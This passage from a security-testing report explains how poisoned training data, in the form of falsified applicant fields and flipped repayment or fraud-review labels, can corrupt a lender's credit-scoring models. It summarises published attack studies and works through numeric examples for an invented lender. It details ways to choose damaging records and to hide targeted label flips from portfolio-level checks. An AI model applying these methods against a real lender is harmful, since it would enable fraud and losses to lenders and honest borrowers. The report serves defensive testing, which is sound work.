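The gap of 0.003 is almost five times that, so chance in training is very unlikely to explain it. All forty models were scored on the same 20,000 loans, and a different 20,000 might give a somewhat different gap. The tester can check this by resampling the test loans and recalculating the gap. The effect is small enough that a validator might accept it.

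The tester then runs the models on all 40,000 applications from the later period, including 800 from builders, and compares each set of models with the clean baseline.

| Measure | Clean models | 200 random defaults relabelled | 200 builders' defaults relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUC | 0.742 | 0.742 | 0.739 |
| Predicted defaults on 400 later builders' loans (actual: 30) | 30 | 29 | 10 |
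| Decisions that differ from a clean model's, out of 40,000 | 400 | 420 | 600 |
| Builders approved, out of 800 | 480 (60%) | 484 (60.5%) | 680 (85%) |
| Extra expected loss | none | about $6,000 | about $72,000 |

Two clean models disagree about 400 applicants, so the attack accounts for roughly 200 of the 600 flipped decisions. Those 200 applicants are only 0.5% of the total, but nearly all of them are builders. The random errors hardly affect builders, so the damage comes from which records were chosen rather than how many.

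To estimate the loss, suppose the clean baseline gives each of the 200 extra builders a 10% risk of default, each would owe $6,000 at default, and the lender would lose 60% of that. The expected loss is 200 × 0.10 × $6,000 × 0.6, or $72,000. If the tester used the poisoned model's estimate of, say, 3% instead, the result would be only $21,600.

The attack success rate depends heavily on how the tester calculates it. The poisoned model approves 85% of builders, but the clean baseline approves 60%, so the attack adds 25 percentage points. Alparslan counts only records that the model classified correctly before the attack. If the tester restricted the count in a similar way, to the 320 builders whom the clean baseline had declined, and the poisoned model approved 200 of them, the success rate would be 62.5%. All three figures describe the same result, so a reader who sees only one needs to know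 how it was calculated.

A drop in AUC barely larger than the one in the invented test can accompany a much larger change in decisions. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) covers evasion rather than poisoning, but it uses peer-to-peer lending data and includes models trained on altered records. With one type of alteration, AUC on about 62,600 clean test loans fell from 0.906 to 0.902. The number of loans the model classed as defaults fell from 17,258 to 14,263, so at least 2,995 classifications changed. The share of actual defaulters it correctly identified fell from 76% to 69%.

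### Public loan data and what it lacks

Researchers outside a lender have to use public data. Two of the usual choices are LendingClub and German Credit, which the literature review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) lists among its references. Another comes from Home Credit, a consumer lender that released data for a forecasting competition.

- **LendingClub** has loans with dates and outcomes, so a tester can train on earlier loans and test on later ones. Some of its fields, such as payments received, come from after the loan was made. A tester who leaves them in gives the model the answer. The file of rejected applications has only a few fields and no outcomes.
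- **German Credit** has 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. Budach and colleagues used a version that corrects errors in the original coding. If a tester holds back 200 loans for testing, a poisoning rate of 0.1% would be less than one of the remaining 800 records.
- **Home Credit** has about 307,000 labelled applications and linked credit histories, which makes it the closest to a lender's own tables. But it counts time in days before each application and gives no calendar dates, so a tester can't set aside later loans.

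All three datasets have selective labels, and none includes the review labels a fraud team would add, the lender's preparation code, its cut-off or a log of who edited what. Researchers can use them to compare attacks and types of model, but not to estimate how exposed a particular lender is to poisoning.

Zhang and Chu used American mortgage disclosure data, which includes declined applicants and many of their details. But its label is the lender's decision rather than whether the borrower repaid, so a model trained on it learns to reproduce loan officers' past decisions.

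No lender appears to have published a poisoning test of its own lending model. Some may have run one and kept it private, because a lender has little reason to publicise a weakness. The nearest public equivalent may be a classroom exercise on pwn.college, a security training site, in which students make one small change to a file of shopping-mall customers so that a 19-year-old who earns $15,000 a year qualifies for a platinum card.

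## How do testers simulate manipulated applicant records, and how do models respond?

The simplest way to make false applicant records is by hand. The tester chooses a scenario that fits the attacker profile, such as a broker who inflates customers' incomes, and edits the copied data to match. A program can instead search for the records that would damage the model most. Researchers have published far more about this second method, mostly outside lending.

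### Records written by hand

*When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, separates poisoning that changes labels from poisoning that changes fields. Brokers and applicants can usually change only fields, so a tester imitating them has to keep the true repayment labels, which makes some obvious schemes backfire.

Suppose 20,000 of the invented lender's past borrowers stated an income above $100,000, and 400 of them (2%) defaulted. A broker then submits 2,000 applications that state incomes above $100,000 for people who earn much less, and 160 of these borrowers (8%) default. The high-income group now has 22,000 loans and 560 defaults, or about 2.5%. A model trained on these records would treat a high income as slightly weaker evidence that a borrower will repay. This hurts honest high earners and makes inflating incomes less useful to the broker in later applications.

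Altering the loan purpose on applications can lower the recorded default rate for that purpose, but training would attribute little of the drop to the purpose itself. If 160 of 2,000 past loans for medical bills defaulted (8%), and a broker writes "medical bills" on 1,000 strong applications of which only 20 default, the recorded rate drops to 6%. But the model is also trained on the high incomes and clean credit files in those 1,000 applications, which already explain why the borrowers repaid.

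Logistic regression makes this precise. During training, each record pulls on the weight of a field in proportion to

$$(\text{predicted probability of default} - \text{label}) \times \text{value of the field}$$

where the label is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. If the model predicts a 2% risk, a repaid loan pulls with a strength of 0.02 and a default with a strength of 0.98, which is 49 times as much. Good borrowers who repay hardly change the model. A false record matters most when its label is surprising given its fields.

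Clusters of similar applicants work better where genuine borrowers are rare. If a lender has only 50 past loans with an unusual profile, 3 of which defaulted (6%), a ring that adds 100 near-identical repaid loans lowers the recorded default rate to 2%. If the ring adds the same 100 loans to a common profile that has 5,000 loans and 300 defaults, the rate falls only from 6% to 5.9%. The drawback for the ring is that few later applicants will have the unusual profile, and two-thirds of the loans with it would be the ring's own.

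A credit officer can read records that a tester wrote by hand and judge whether they would get past the lender's staff. But the tester will find only the damage they thought to look for, which is the main reason to try a search as well.

### Letting a program choose the records

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, carried out what they describe as the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression. These models predict a number, such as an interest rate, instead of a yes-or-no outcome. The attack has the same nested structure as the general poisoning problem, with the attacker's goal set to maximum damage:

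$$\max_{D_p}\; W(D', \theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\, \theta)$$

In the inner step, as before, the lender trains the model on both the clean data D_tr and the poisoned records D_p. In the outer step, the attacker picks the poisoned records that maximise W, the trained model's mean squared error (MSE) on clean data D′. MSE is the average of the squared differences between predicted and true values.

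The search starts from copies of random training loans, each with a false interest rate. Jagielski and colleagues then run an eleven-line algorithm, which in words is:

1. Set a counter to zero.
2. Train the model on the clean data plus the starting poisoned records.
3. Begin a loop.
4. Measure the model's error on the clean data.
5. Carry the current model over into the new round.
6. Take the poisoned records one at a time.
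7. Move the record's fields in the direction that raises the clean error fastest, keeping every value within its allowed range.
8. Retrain the model with the moved record in place, then go back to line 6 until every record has had its turn.
9. Measure the clean error again.
10. Add one to the counter.
11. Stop if the error has changed by less than 0.00001 since the last round. Otherwise return to line 4.

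The difficult part is finding the direction in line 7, because moving a record affects the error only through the retrained model. The chain rule splits the effect in two:

$$\nabla_{x_c} W = (\nabla_{x_c}\theta)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\theta} W$$

The first factor is how much the model's parameters change when the poisoned record x_c moves. The second is how much the clean error changes when the parameters change, which is easy to compute. To compute the first, Jagielski and colleagues use the fact that training stops where the slope of the training loss is zero. When the record moves, the parameters have to shift to keep that slope at zero, and this gives a set of linear equations that a computer can solve exactly.

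A model with a single parameter shows how this works. Suppose a lender charges everyone the average rate in its data. Nine clean loans average 12%, and the attacker adds one at 22%, so the model charges 13%. Each percentage point added to the false loan's rate raises the model's rate by 0.1 points. At 13%, the mean squared error on the clean loans grows at a rate of 2 per point of increase in the model's rate. Multiplying 0.1 by 2 gives a predicted increase in error of 0.2 for each point added to the false loan's rate. Raising that rate to 23% increases the error by 0.21, from 1 to 1.21, excluding the error due to the ordinary spread in rates.

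The slope gets steeper as the false loan moves further from the average, so the search pushes the loan to the edge of the allowed range. The starting value matters because at exactly the average, 12%, the slope is zero and the search would not move the loan at all. Jagielski and colleagues scale every value to between 0 and 1 and try two ways of setting the false starting rate. One mirrors the true rate, so 0.3 becomes 0.7, and the other moves it to the opposite extreme, so 0.3 becomes 1.

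They also vary whether the search can change the false rate as well as the fields, and whether it measures error on the clean training data or a separate validation set.

### A much faster attack

Because the search tends to end at extreme values, Jagielski and colleagues also tested a statistical attack that generates extreme records directly. It draws random records from a bell-shaped distribution with the same averages and correlations as the training data, then rounds every field to the top or bottom of its range. It queries the model for its predicted rate and gives the record whichever extreme rate is further from that prediction. The attacker needs only rough statistics about the data and a way to query the model. Because the attack requires no retraining, generating the records took about a hundredth of a second on the loan data, compared with an average of 160 seconds for the search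 against one of the models.

Jagielski and colleagues describe the resulting records as similar to genuine ones because their averages and correlations come from the data. That description seems generous, since after rounding, every applicant has either the lowest or the highest possible value in each field. Loan purpose is stored as one yes-or-no column per purpose, so a record could have two purposes or none. A lender's basic data checks would probably remove many of these records before training.

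### What happened on the loan data

The loan experiment used public data from LendingClub, with 887,383 loans and 75 fields. Jagielski and colleagues sampled 5,000 loans for the attacks, then cut this to 1,400 to match the size of their house-price dataset. They split these equally into training, validation and test sets, which left about 467 loans for training. Each result is an average over five runs.

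The models predicted the interest rate on a loan, not whether the borrower would default. They were not realistic pricing models because their inputs included the amount of principal already paid off, which LendingClub records only after a loan is issued.

Jagielski and colleagues studied four types of linear regression. Ordinary least squares minimises the squared error. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squares of the weights. LASSO instead penalises their absolute values, which sets many of them to zero, and elastic net combines the two penalties. For the loan data, they report results only for ridge and LASSO.

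They tested poisoning rates from 4% to 20% in steps of four points. The paper's text prints the rate as n/N, which would be the clean share of the data. The formula beside it shows that they meant p/N, the usual definition. The errors for LASSO at the three highest rates were:

| False starting rate | What the search changes | Error it maximises | 12% poisoned | 16% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
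| Mirrored | Fields | Training | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Extreme | Fields | Training | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| Mirrored | Fields and rate | Training | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| Extreme | Fields and rate | Training | 0.029 | 0.0316 | 0.032 |
| Extreme | Fields and rate | Validation | 0.030 | 0.0338 | 0.0376 |

The first row is a baseline adapted from an earlier attack on classifiers. At 20% poisoning, the best search produced 39% more error than that baseline. The clean model's error appears in a plot but not in the table, so the table compares the attacks only with each other.

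These errors are hard to interpret on a scale from 0 to 1. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* used LendingClub loans with interest rates from 5.32% to 30.99%. If the 2018 data had a similar range, an MSE of 0.0376 corresponds to a typical error of about 5 percentage points. Predicting the average rate for every loan would give a typical error of about 4.5 points, so the poisoned model was probably slightly less accurate than that.

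Jagielski and colleagues report that their attack raised error to as much as 155.7 times that of a clean model, but this figure comes from a dataset other than the loan data. For LASSO on the loan data, it would require a clean error of about 0.0002, and they describe the clean error on loans as already high. They think the attacks did less relative damage there because a linear model doesn't fit interest rates very closely even without poisoning. In a medical dataset, they calculated that poisoning a LASSO model changed half of patients' predicted drug doses by at least 139%. They did no equivalent calculation for borrowers.

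For a lender, the more worrying result is that the attacker needed to know so little. On the loan data, the statistical attack caused 11% more error than the best search against LASSO and about the same against ridge. Jagielski and colleagues also ran the search on a substitute training set and tested the resulting poisoned records on the real one. These records caused 3% more error against LASSO, and 10% more against ridge, than records built from the real training set. The difference may be luck, but the attack evidently didn't need the exact training data.

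Even the lowest poisoning rate, 4%, would mean adding 8,333 false loans to the invented lender's 200,000. The attacker could also write any value in any field, including a rate the lender had set, which makes this an insider's attack. The same study proposes a defence called TRIM, which trains on the records that fit the model best.

### Later work has not filled the gap

*Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (2023) also uses LendingClub data, this time to predict defaults. The experimenters use federated training and make some of the participants malicious. Each malicious participant controls its whole contribution to the model, so it has far more power than a broker or an applicant.

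Researchers are still improving the two-level method. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) applies it to logistic regression, which lenders have traditionally used to predict default, with poisoning budgets of 5% to 20%. None of its dataset descriptions mentions loans, and its financial example is predicting the daily direction of the S&P 500 share index. The method uses only numeric fields because it needs values that can vary continuously between 0 and 1. On a lender's data, it would have to ignore loan purpose, home ownership and type of job.

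### Tree models need a search or a stand-in

Many lenders use gradient-boosted trees, and the gradient method fails on them. Changing a false record's income from $41,000 to $41,100 usually has no effect, because the record stays on the same side of every split. If the income keeps changing, a small move eventually makes training choose a different split, and the predictions jump. The slope is zero almost everywhere, so line 7 of the algorithm has no useful gradient.

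One way to choose which records to falsify is to try changes and keep those that do the most damage. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (2024), by Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, shows how quickly the computation grows. Choosing the best 10 records to falsify out of 1,000 would mean checking about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations. A greedy search, which falsifies the single most damaging record and then looks for the next, needs far less computation, but may still require training 2.5 million trees to choose 500 records out of 5,000. Choosing 200 of the invented lender's 200,000 loans this way could mean retraining the model 40 million times, which would take 463 days at one second each.

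Timber, the attack that Calzavara and colleagues propose, saves time by rebuilding only part of each tree. Falsifying one record rarely changes the splits near the top, because these depend on many other records. In their example with 1,000 records, the program has to rebuild only a branch containing 400 of them. Timber changes labels, not applicants' fields, and Calzavara and colleagues didn't design it for lending.

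They extend it to random forests, which combine many separately trained trees. Gradient-boosted trees would be harder because each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so changing an early tree affects all the later ones.

Linear models have a similar problem when each label is either flipped or left unchanged. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) proved that finding the fewest label flips that could change one chosen decision is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for every large dataset.

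The other solution is a surrogate, a model with usable gradients that stands in for the trees. The tester optimises the false records against the surrogate, adds them to the real training data and retrains the trees. *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (2020) used a neural network as a surrogate to attack decision trees, random forests and LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program, but tested only evasion attacks.

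*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which covers models pretrained to make predictions from tables, includes two checks that testers could use. One measures how often the surrogate and the real model agree on unaltered records. The other compares the optimised changes with random changes of the same size to show whether the optimisation made any difference.

These checks also come from evasion, and for poisoning it is not enough that the surrogate and the real model agree on today's applicants. Two models can make the same decisions now and still react differently to new training records. For example, a tree might isolate a small cluster that a neural network would treat like the records around it. The tester should therefore report only what happens to the real model after retraining. If the attack fails, the surrogate may just have been a poor match.

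### Most optimised records could not exist

Mathematical attacks have no built-in rules for keeping applicant records realistic. In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (2020), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues tested how much this matters on an overdraft-approval system that the Luxembourg bank BGL BNP Paribas had built. The system was a random forest of 500 trees, which the bank had trained on 275,000 requests labelled by whether the customer repaid on time.

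A standard evasion attack changed the model's decision in 75% of cases, but none of the altered requests satisfied the bank's rules, so the real success rate was zero.

The rules are fairly ordinary. Of the 46 fields, an attacker could change 16. The other 30 included histories that the bank had compiled over time. Some fields also have to agree with each other. In an example that Ghamizi and colleagues give, a customer's debt rate must equal monthly repayments divided by monthly income. Other fields can take only listed values, and an overdraft has to exceed the account balance or it isn't an overdraft. (A confidentiality agreement kept them from publishing the bank's actual fields.)

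They then built an evolutionary search, which creates many altered requests, keeps the best and varies those again. It scored each request on whether it obeyed the rules, fooled the model, stayed close to the original and obtained a large overdraft. The search found valid attacks for 8.45% of the real requests, producing about 13,000 altered requests. When they retrained the model on those examples, the same attack stopped working under similar conditions.

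Searching exhaustively for valid records can be impractical. Ghamizi and colleagues also tried an attack that turns the forest into a logic problem. They ran it on public home-equity credit data with half as many fields and much simpler rules, but it had found no valid records after 20 hours.

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* uses a looser set of limits on 396,030 LendingClub loans. Attacks can change only annual income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving balance, the share of available credit in use, loan purpose and postcode. In a preliminary test without these limits, two gradient attacks lowered AUC to 0.78 and 0.74. With the limits and the same size of change, AUC fell from about 0.90 to between 0.86 and 0.87 across three types of model.

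An attack that searches for the smallest change needed to cross the decision boundary lowered a logistic regression model's AUC only from 0.904 to 0.870, but it cut the share of defaulters the model caught from 76% to 56%.

The limits still allow some odd applicants. The attacks can change income and debt-to-income ratio separately, although the ratio depends on income. They can also change a field by a tenth of its range. For example, if the dataset kept incomes up to $1 million, an attack could add almost $100,000 to an applicant's income, which is more than the median income of $64,000. The benchmark paper acknowledges that its attacks don't fully account for feasibility or lenders' checks.

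For the invented lender, a tester might write the rules down like this:

| Field | Who could change it | What it must agree with | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated income | Applicant, broker or insider | Job and debt-to-income ratio | Payslips or bank account data |
| Debt-to-income ratio | Insider; otherwise the software computes it | Income and monthly debt payments | Same as for income and debts |
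| Loan purpose | Applicant, broker or insider | Loan amount and product | Often none |
| Late payments | Furnisher or insider | Account ages and balances | A fresh copy of the bureau file |

After each step of the search, the tester's program can restore the locked fields, recompute the ratios and discard any record that would fail an outside check. It helps to report the damage with and without these rules. A large difference means that the lender's data checks provide much of the model's protection, so weakening them would be risky.

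### What evasion results can say about poisoning

The rules about valid records also apply to poisoning, because a lender that rejects impossible applications or cleans its training data would remove impossible records. The success rates from the two lending studies don't apply, because each altered record in those studies had to get a wrong decision from a trained model once. A poisoned record has to change the next model, even though that model is also trained on thousands of genuine records.

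Applicants who want to poison the next model must also be approved by the current one. The records that would change the next model most are good outcomes among people who look risky, but the lender declines those people. A tester simulating an applicant ring should therefore discard every candidate record that the current model would reject, which leaves mainly borrowers just above the cut-off. An insider who edits the database doesn't face this limit, although a booked loan with a failing score may prompt someone to ask who approved it.

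The peer-to-peer benchmark comes closer to poisoning when it trains models on altered records. In each altered training set, 20% of the records had changed fields but kept their true labels, as a defence meant to teach the models to resist evasion. The logistic regression models trained on these sets had AUCs of 0.898 to 0.903 on clean test loans and caught 71% to 77% of defaulters. The one trained on clean data had an AUC of 0.904 and caught 76%.

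AUC sometimes rose above the clean figure, reaching 0.948, when the test loans were altered by the same method as the training records. According to the benchmark paper, some attacks shifted the fields by a fixed amount, which the models learned to recognise as a sign of default. A broker who inflated every weak customer's income by the same amount might teach the lender's next model to spot those customers.

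This is only weak evidence that lending models can tolerate false fields, because the benchmark's attacks used changes meant to fool an existing model. Changes meant to damage the next model trained on the altered data could do more harm with the same number of records.

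## What do false repayment and review labels do, at once and over repeated retraining?

An insider who can edit labels doesn't need to invent applicants. They can leave the application data accurate and change only the recorded loan outcomes. A security tester imitating this insider can choose which labels to change at random, limit the changes to one segment of borrowers, or use a program to search for the most damaging ones. The results depend heavily on this choice. They also depend on what happens after the first retraining, because a lender's decisions determine which outcomes it sees next.

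### Random flips mostly create false defaults

The simplest test reverses the labels of randomly chosen loans. At the invented lender, flipping 1% of the labels, or 2,000, relabels about 1,900 repaid loans as defaults and about 100 defaults as repaid. The recorded default rate rises from 5% to 5.9%, and 16% of the recorded defaults are false.

For a group of borrowers with a true default rate of p, flipping a random share q of the labels gives

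$$\text{recorded default rate} = (1-q)\,p + q\,(1-p) = q + (1-2q)\,p$$

With q at 1%, a group that defaults 7.5% of the time appears to default 8.35% of the time. If the model learned this higher rate exactly, a lender that declines anyone with a predicted risk of 8% or more would start turning the group away.

An attacker who wants loans approved would change only the labels on defaults, marking them as repaid. The simplest attack in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* also flips labels in only one direction, from malicious to benign.

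The type of model matters too, though the evidence on how is mixed. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared two linear models with a random forest. They trained each model on 8,000 small pictures, either handwritten digits or clothing, and gave wrong labels to a random 5%, 10% or 20% of them. The table shows the percentage of 2,000 correctly labelled test pictures that each model recognised.

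| Pictures | Model | Clean | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Logistic regression | 90.05 | 87.65 | 85.90 | 83.00 |
| Digits | Linear support vector machine | 84.00 | 81.25 | 80.45 | 79.05 |
| Digits | Random forest | 94.75 | 94.20 | 94.40 | 94.00 |
| Clothing | Logistic regression | 82.95 | 81.05 | 79.75 | 77.95 |
| Clothing | Linear support vector machine | 76.65 | 71.50 | 70.05 | 70.65 |
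| Clothing | Random forest | 84.55 | 83.85 | 83.95 | 84.35 |

Logistic regression lost up to 7.05 percentage points, and the linear support vector machine, which also separates classes with straight boundaries, lost up to 6.6. The forest never lost more than 0.75, probably because it takes a vote among 100 trees, so errors in the few trees affected by a wrong label often don't change the result. Each figure comes from a single random seed, and differences of half a point are probably luck, since the forest did better on the clothing pictures with 20% wrong labels than with 5%.

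Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, found almost the reverse. They used 8,054 malware samples from seven families and flipped 10% to 100% of the training labels. The random forest was the least robust of their models, while a support vector machine's performance hardly changed until more than 60% of the labels were wrong. Gradient boosting held up well in one implementation but much less well in XGBoost and LightGBM, which suggests that a model's settings can matter as much as its type.

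Neither ranking carries over directly to lending, so a tester has to measure the effect on the lender's own model. One reason is the number of classes. With seven malware families, and wrong labels spread evenly over the other six, the true label remains the most common one until about 86% of the labels are wrong. A loan has only two outcomes, so all the wrong labels fall on the one alternative. On loan data with 30% false labels, Maurino's logistic regression and random forest ended up with almost the same F1 score.

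### 300 false labels can halve a segment's default rate

The 1,000 relabelled defaults make up 0.5% of the lender's records but 10% of its defaults. Within a segment, the share of defaults relabelled can be far higher.

Suppose 4,000 of the 200,000 loans were for home repairs. The current model predicted that about 7% of these borrowers would default, but 600 of them did, or 15%. The next retraining should lead the model to decline most such applicants. Before it happens, an insider relabels 300 of the 600 defaults as repaid. The recorded default rate for home-repair loans drops to 7.5%, just under the lender's 8% cut-off, and the rate for the whole portfolio drops from 5.00% to 4.85%.

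| False labels | Recorded default rate, portfolio | Recorded default rate, home repairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00% | 15.00% |
| 300 random labels, flipped in both directions | 5.14% | 15.11% |
| 300 random defaults relabelled as repaid | 4.85% | 14.55% |
| 300 home-repair defaults relabelled as repaid | 4.85% | 7.50% |

Someone watching only the portfolio's default rate would see 4.85% whether the insider chose the defaults at random or took them all from one segment. If the lender made another 4,000 of these loans and lost $3,600 on each default, it would lose about $2.16 million, twice as much as the poisoned model predicts.

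*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) reports a similar effect in a model that recognises vehicles by their sound. Trucks made up about 3% of the training recordings. Relabelling 48 of them as cars, 0.5% of all training labels, led the model to classify 95.7% of test trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The paper says that if a class makes up a share β of the data, getting all of it wrong lowers accuracy by at most β. This limit holds for errors on the trucks themselves, but it leaves out mistakes that false labels could cause on other vehicles. The figures are also slightly odd, because misclassifying nearly all the trucks should have lowered accuracy by almost three points unless the clean model already got most of them wrong in some other way.

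The limit is still a useful warning for lenders. At the invented lender, a model that predicted repayment for everybody would be 95% accurate.

Review labels cover far fewer loans than repayment labels, so one person's edits can make up a larger share of them. Suppose the invented lender's fraud team reviews 2,000 loans, of which 200 are fraudulent, and a dishonest analyst marks the 20 frauds among their own cases as "cleared". This falsifies 0.01% of the lender's loan records and 1% of its review labels, but removes 10% of its known frauds.

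A fraud model trained on those labels would treat the 20 frauds as legitimate, and if they all came through the same broker, it might learn that the broker's applications are safe. But the same labels could make the lending model rate honest borrowers who resemble the fraudsters as riskier. The lender leaves confirmed fraud out of that model's training data, so clearing the 20 loans puts them back in, probably as defaults.

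### Letting a program choose the labels

Zhao and colleagues distinguish random label flips from those an attacker chooses strategically. A program can simulate a strategic degradation attack by using greedy search to choose which labels to flip, estimating each possible flip's effect instead of retraining the model to measure it.

Logistic regression makes the estimate fairly easy. Changing a label from default to repaid changes that loan's pull on each weight by exactly the value of the field, whatever risk the model had predicted. The log-odds of default for an applicant with fields x_t then change by roughly

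$$-\,x_t^{\top} H^{-1} x_j$$

where x_j holds the fields of the relabelled loan and H measures how firmly the training data as a whole hold the weights in place. The change is largest when the relabelled loan shares features with the applicant that few other loans have.

For a model that has no fields and gives everyone the average risk, H is the number of loans times the default rate times the repayment rate. This is 200,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9,500 for the whole portfolio and 4,000 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 510 for a separate model of the home-repair loans. The first false label would therefore move the segment's log-odds by 1/510, about 19 times as much as the 1/9,500 it would move the portfolio's. A program searching for the labels that would help one applicant most will often choose loans from that applicant's own segment.

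*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) studies a stronger attacker, who chooses new flips in every round of training. The attacker can write to a fixed share of each batch and flip the labels on a fixed share of those records. With shares of 10% and 20%, for example, the attacker could flip at most 2% of the labels in the batch. One of the paper's realistic cases is an employee of a data provider who can edit labels but not other fields. At a lender, though, such a person would normally edit the stored labels before training and couldn't react as the model learned, so a tester using this method would probably overstate the threat.

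### How many false labels would change one decision?

Gupta and colleagues proved that it is hard to find the fewest label flips that change one decision of a linear model. Their proof starts from a known hard puzzle, which is to find the smallest set of towns on a map that touches every road. Each town becomes a training record with one label, and each road becomes a record with the other. They construct the fields and the target so that every road needs a false label on the town at one of its ends (flipping the road's own label instead doesn't reduce the number of flips needed). A fast way to find the fewest flips would therefore also solve the puzzle, and nobody knows a fast method that works on every map.

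They settle for a lower and an upper bound on the number of flips:

- For the lower bound, they divide the training data into small groups. In each group, a solver finds the straight boundary that gives the target the desired label and puts the fewest records on the wrong side. They then add up these counts. A single boundary for all the data can't do better than a separate one for each group, so the true answer can't be lower than the sum.
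- For the upper bound, they add copies of the target with the desired label, one more than there are training records, and train an ordinary linear model. If the model gives the target the desired label, they count the original records it gets wrong. Flipping those labels would make the data fit the model's boundary, so the true answer can't be higher.

One of Gupta and colleagues' 15 datasets was a public loan dataset with 11,200 training records and 18 fields. Across 2,800 test applicants, the lower bound averaged 111 label flips, or 1% of the training labels, and the upper bound averaged 3,548, or 32%. When they flipped the labels behind the upper bound and retrained the model, it gave the desired result 93% of the time.

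The figure of 3,548 false labels includes all the flips needed to make every label agree with the boundary, as the definition requires, so changing one decision doesn't necessarily take that many. Loan data usually needs many flips to meet this requirement because people with similar applications can have different outcomes. If the best boundary gets 3,000 loans wrong before anyone tampers with the data, those 3,000 count towards the total even for an applicant who already has the desired result.

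An earlier method that Gupta and colleagues tested for comparison gives a better idea of how many labels an attacker would have to flip. It requires knowledge of the lender's model and aims only to change the prediction. On the loan data, it found a set of labels to flip for 60% of applicants, with an average of 42 flips, or 0.4% of the labels. But those flips produced the desired result only 46% of the time.

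The bounds are more informative for data that a straight boundary separates well. In a set of 1,404 handwritten digits, changing two labels was enough to allow a boundary that classifies a particular 0 as a 4. Gupta and colleagues suggest that someone who disputes a decision could use a list of these labels to find and challenge wrong ones. A lender could reasonably recheck 2 or 42 labels for a declined applicant, but 3,548 would probably be too many.

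### Missing and late outcomes

Everything so far concerns a single retraining. To see what false labels do over repeated retraining, the tester also has to reproduce how the lender gets its labels.

Most applicants a lender declines never get a repayment label, a problem known as selective labels. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that this affects testing as well as training. Approved borrowers are the ones an earlier model scored as least risky, so a model tested only on them looks better than it would on all applicants.

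The labels also take twelve months to arrive, so if the invented lender retrains every quarter, it will retrain several times before it has full outcomes for the first loans that a poisoned model approved. Missed payments would give it some earlier warning.

Some lenders estimate the missing labels for declined applicants, which researchers call reject inference. One method labels a declined applicant as a default if the model's predicted risk exceeds a chosen level. Kozodoi and colleagues warn that mistakes in a model trained on approved loans can spread through these labels.

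Poisoned labels could spread widely. Suppose the invented lender has also declined 4,000 home-repair applicants and labels anyone with a predicted default risk above 10% as a default. For simplicity, assume the model predicts the segment's recorded default rate for all of them. A model trained on the true labels would predict 15% and label all 4,000 as defaults. One trained on the poisoned labels would predict 7.5% and label all 4,000 as repaid, so 300 false labels would change 4,000 others.

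A gentler method called parcelling groups declined applicants by score and labels a share of each group as defaults. Here, using the poisoned model, it would label 300 of the 4,000 declined applicants as defaults instead of 600. Even if the lender later corrected the original 300 edits, the segment would still show 900 defaults in 8,000 records, or 11.25%, until the lender re-estimated the declined applicants' labels.

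These figures come from arithmetic, not experiments. Kozodoi (2019) reported in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* that labelling declined applicants in repeated rounds worked better than earlier methods on real credit data. The later study describes the potential gains from reject inference as modest, so a lender worried about poisoning might lose little by dropping it.

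### Running the loop

A simulation over time repeats six steps for each quarter:

1. Score the quarter's applications with the current model.
2. Approve the applicants whose predicted risk is below the cut-off.
3. Record the outcomes of approved loans only, once they are twelve months old.
4. Add the quarter's poisoned records.
5. Drop the oldest quarter from the training data.
6. Retrain the model and return to step 1.

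For the clean baseline, the tester runs the same loop without step 4, because approvals shape the next training data even when nobody tampers with it.

Suppose the training data always covers the latest four quarters, with 50,000 loans each, and the attacker poisons 1% of each new quarter, or 500 loans. The first retraining uses one poisoned quarter and three clean ones, so 0.25% of the training data is poisoned. That share rises to 0.5%, 0.75% and 1% over the next three retrainings, then stays at 1% because each new poisoned quarter replaces an old one. A tester who retrains only once would measure the effect of 0.25% poisoning rather than the eventual 1%.

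This path depends on how the lender treats old data. If the lender gives recent loans more weight, the poison takes effect sooner. If a loan's weight shrinks by about 39% with each quarter of age, the poisoned share of the total weight would be 0.46%, 0.73%, 0.90% and 1% after four successive retrainings. If the lender never drops old data, the share reaches only 0.5% after four retrainings, but the false records stay in the data after the attack ends.

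At step 3, a poisoned model will approve some people whom the real lender declined, and nobody knows whether they would have repaid. The tester has to simulate their outcomes, for instance from the clean baseline's predictions, and later rounds depend more and more on these simulated outcomes.

### When approvals amplify the poison, and when they correct it

A lender tends to correct for false labels that make risky borrowers look safe, because it keeps approving those borrowers and sees them default. Suppose the 4,000 home-repair loans came evenly from four quarters, each with 150 defaults, and the insider relabelled 75 in each. If the insider then stops, the next retraining replaces a falsified quarter with an accurately labelled one, and the recorded default rate rises from 7.5% to 9.4%, already above the cut-off. To keep the rate at 7.5%, the insider would have to falsify another 75 labels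 every quarter, and a ring that relied on genuine repaid loans would have to keep paying interest on new ones.

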